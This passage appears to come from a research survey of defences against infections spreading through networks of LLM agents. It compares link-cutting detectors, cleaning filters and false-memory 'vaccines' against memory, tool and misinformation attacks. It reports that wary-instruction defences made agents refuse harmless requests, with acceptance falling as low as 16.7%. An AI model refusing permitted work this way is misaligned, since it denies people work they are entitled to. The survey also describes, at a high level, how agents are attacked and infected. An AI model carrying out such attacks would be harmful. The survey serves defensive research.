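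Containment doesn't repair what agents already remember. Once the home assistant had absorbed the faulty schedule, neither strategy produced any correct answers. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, describes recovery as the remaining challenge, since most systems only detect or block unsafe behaviour. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that most already contained the evidence needed to stop the failure. The systems detected a problem in a third of the runs, but this never led them to remove the faulty information.

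### Cutting off suspicious agents

Another approach is to look for agents that behave oddly and cut their links, without tracing what others have read. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on normal conversations only. The detector compares each agent's messages with those of its neighbours and of the whole system, then cuts all the links of the three most suspicious agents. The table gives the results for teams running GPT-4o-mini in which three agents defended misleading answers to common-sense questions. Attack success is the share of agents giving wrong answers after three rounds. Detector accuracy is the chance that the detector scores an attacker as more suspicious than a normal agent.

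| Layout | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, links cut | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 50% | 22% | 86% |
| Chain | 42% | 24% | 80% |
| Random | 42% | 30% | 75% |
| Tree | 33% | 24% | 75% |

The defence helped most where the detector was most accurate, so finding the attackers may have mattered more than the layout. The method also reduced attacks on agents' memories in larger teams, from 29.5% to 5.6% with 20 agents and from 20.9% to 3.8% with 50. These tests all had exactly three attackers, the same number of agents the method cuts off. With one attacker, the same rule would isolate at least two innocent agents, and one of them could be the only bridge between two teams.

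Zhou and colleagues found that when a defence treated only the original attackers, and not the infected agents as well, attack success was 11% higher for attacks on memory and 30% higher for attacks through tools. Their own system, INFA-Guard, keeps the links between agents. It replaces suspected attackers with copies of a trusted agent and uses a language model to remove harmful content from infected agents' replies.

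In random networks of agents running GPT-4o-mini, tool attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time without a defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard, which cuts links, and 2.1% with INFA-Guard, which keeps them. Memory attacks succeeded 38.3%, 18.0% and 6.1% of the time, respectively. Because the two systems also use different detectors, it is unclear how much of INFA-Guard's advantage over G-Safeguard came from keeping the links.

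Cutting links looks much more effective in these results than in Zhan and colleagues' tests, where 12 of 54 runs were clean, but the standards differ. Attack success can be low even if a few agents still give wrong answers, whereas one wrong protected action spoils a run in the Airlock tests. BlindGuard also acts right after the agents' first messages, before those messages can spread in the next round.

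Checking what agents pass on can also limit spread without cutting any links. Xie and colleagues added a layer that tracks where each claim came from and filters errors out of messages, which prevented final infection in at least 89% of runs. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, had agents check themselves for a hostile image by simulating their own future conversations. An infected agent tends to retrieve the same image whatever the conversation, so low variety is a sign of infection, and the agent can then delete the image. The highest infection rate fell from over 95% to below 5.47%. Agents in that system met in random pairs each round, so there were no lasting hubs or bridges to isolate.

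### The cost to cooperation

A defence that leaves every link in place can still stop useful work if it makes agents too suspicious. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured this with seven agents in a simulated chemistry laboratory. An attacker told one agent to cause an explosion, and the researchers counted how often the agents avoided it. They separately tested whether agents would accept harmless but unusual requests. The agents all ran on OpenAI models from 2024.

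| Defence given to every agent | Explosion avoided | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instructions to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instructions to be wary and resist the spread | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The false memories, which Peigné and colleagues call vaccines, showed the agent safely handling an unrelated malicious request. On average, they did not measurably reduce cooperation, while the general instructions reduced it substantially. With one version of GPT-4o, the instructions lowered acceptance of odd but harmless requests from 91.7% to 16.7%. Accepting such requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, and newer models may respond differently.

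Refusals of harmless requests add up along a chain of agents, which is a reason to protect only a few of them. Suppose a harmless request has to pass through three agents, and each accepts it independently at the average rate. The request gets through 66% of the time if no agent has been told to be wary, 40% if only the bridge has, and 14% if all three have. Giving the bridge a false memory instead might protect it while blocking fewer harmless requests, though nobody has tested that on a bridge.

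### When to trace and when to rank

An operator with complete and timely logs has little reason to guess from centrality which agents an infection has reached. Contact tracers likewise isolate people based on whom they have met, not how many people they usually meet. A hub that hasn't read the faulty output can keep working, while an agent with only two contacts may need isolating at once if it has read it. Zhan and colleagues didn't test a ranking by degree or betweenness, so the size of the advantage over centrality is unknown.

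An agent's position in the network still matters once the trace is complete. If all 11 agents in one group of the 23-agent network have read a hostile instruction and X has not, full quarantine would pause those 11 agents. Isolating X would protect the other group, and the network would lose one agent and the work that X carries between the groups.

Airlock's estimate of the work lost by isolating an agent was close to zero if the agent was idle at the moment of the alert, even if it had tasks to come. It could therefore underestimate the effect of isolating a bridge that was waiting for its next hand-off, even though two teams depended on it. In an offline check, basing the estimate on the work agents were still likely to do raised the correlation between estimated and actual work lost from 0.13 to 0.7.

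Lost work also affects whether to isolate a bridge in advance. Suppose there is a 2% chance each week that an outbreak reaches X, and that the second group would then lose 11 agent-weeks of work. Isolating X permanently saves an average of 0.22 agent-weeks a week. If two agent-weeks of work depend on X every week, permanent isolation loses nine times as much work as it saves. Isolating X for one day after an alert loses about 0.3 agent-weeks, which is worthwhile even if only one alert in 30 is real, provided the isolation comes in time.

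Advance protection remains useful where tracing can't work, for example if the logs are missing, the source is unknown or the infection spreads faster than the log can track it. It is also the only measure here that can reduce the spread before an alert, which made up nearly half of the total spread in the typical late case. For a busy bridge or hub, advance protection would usually mean a warning or a filter instead of isolation. If an operator can't log everything, bridges are a good place to start. In the 23-agent network, logging X's two links would record every message that passes between the groups.
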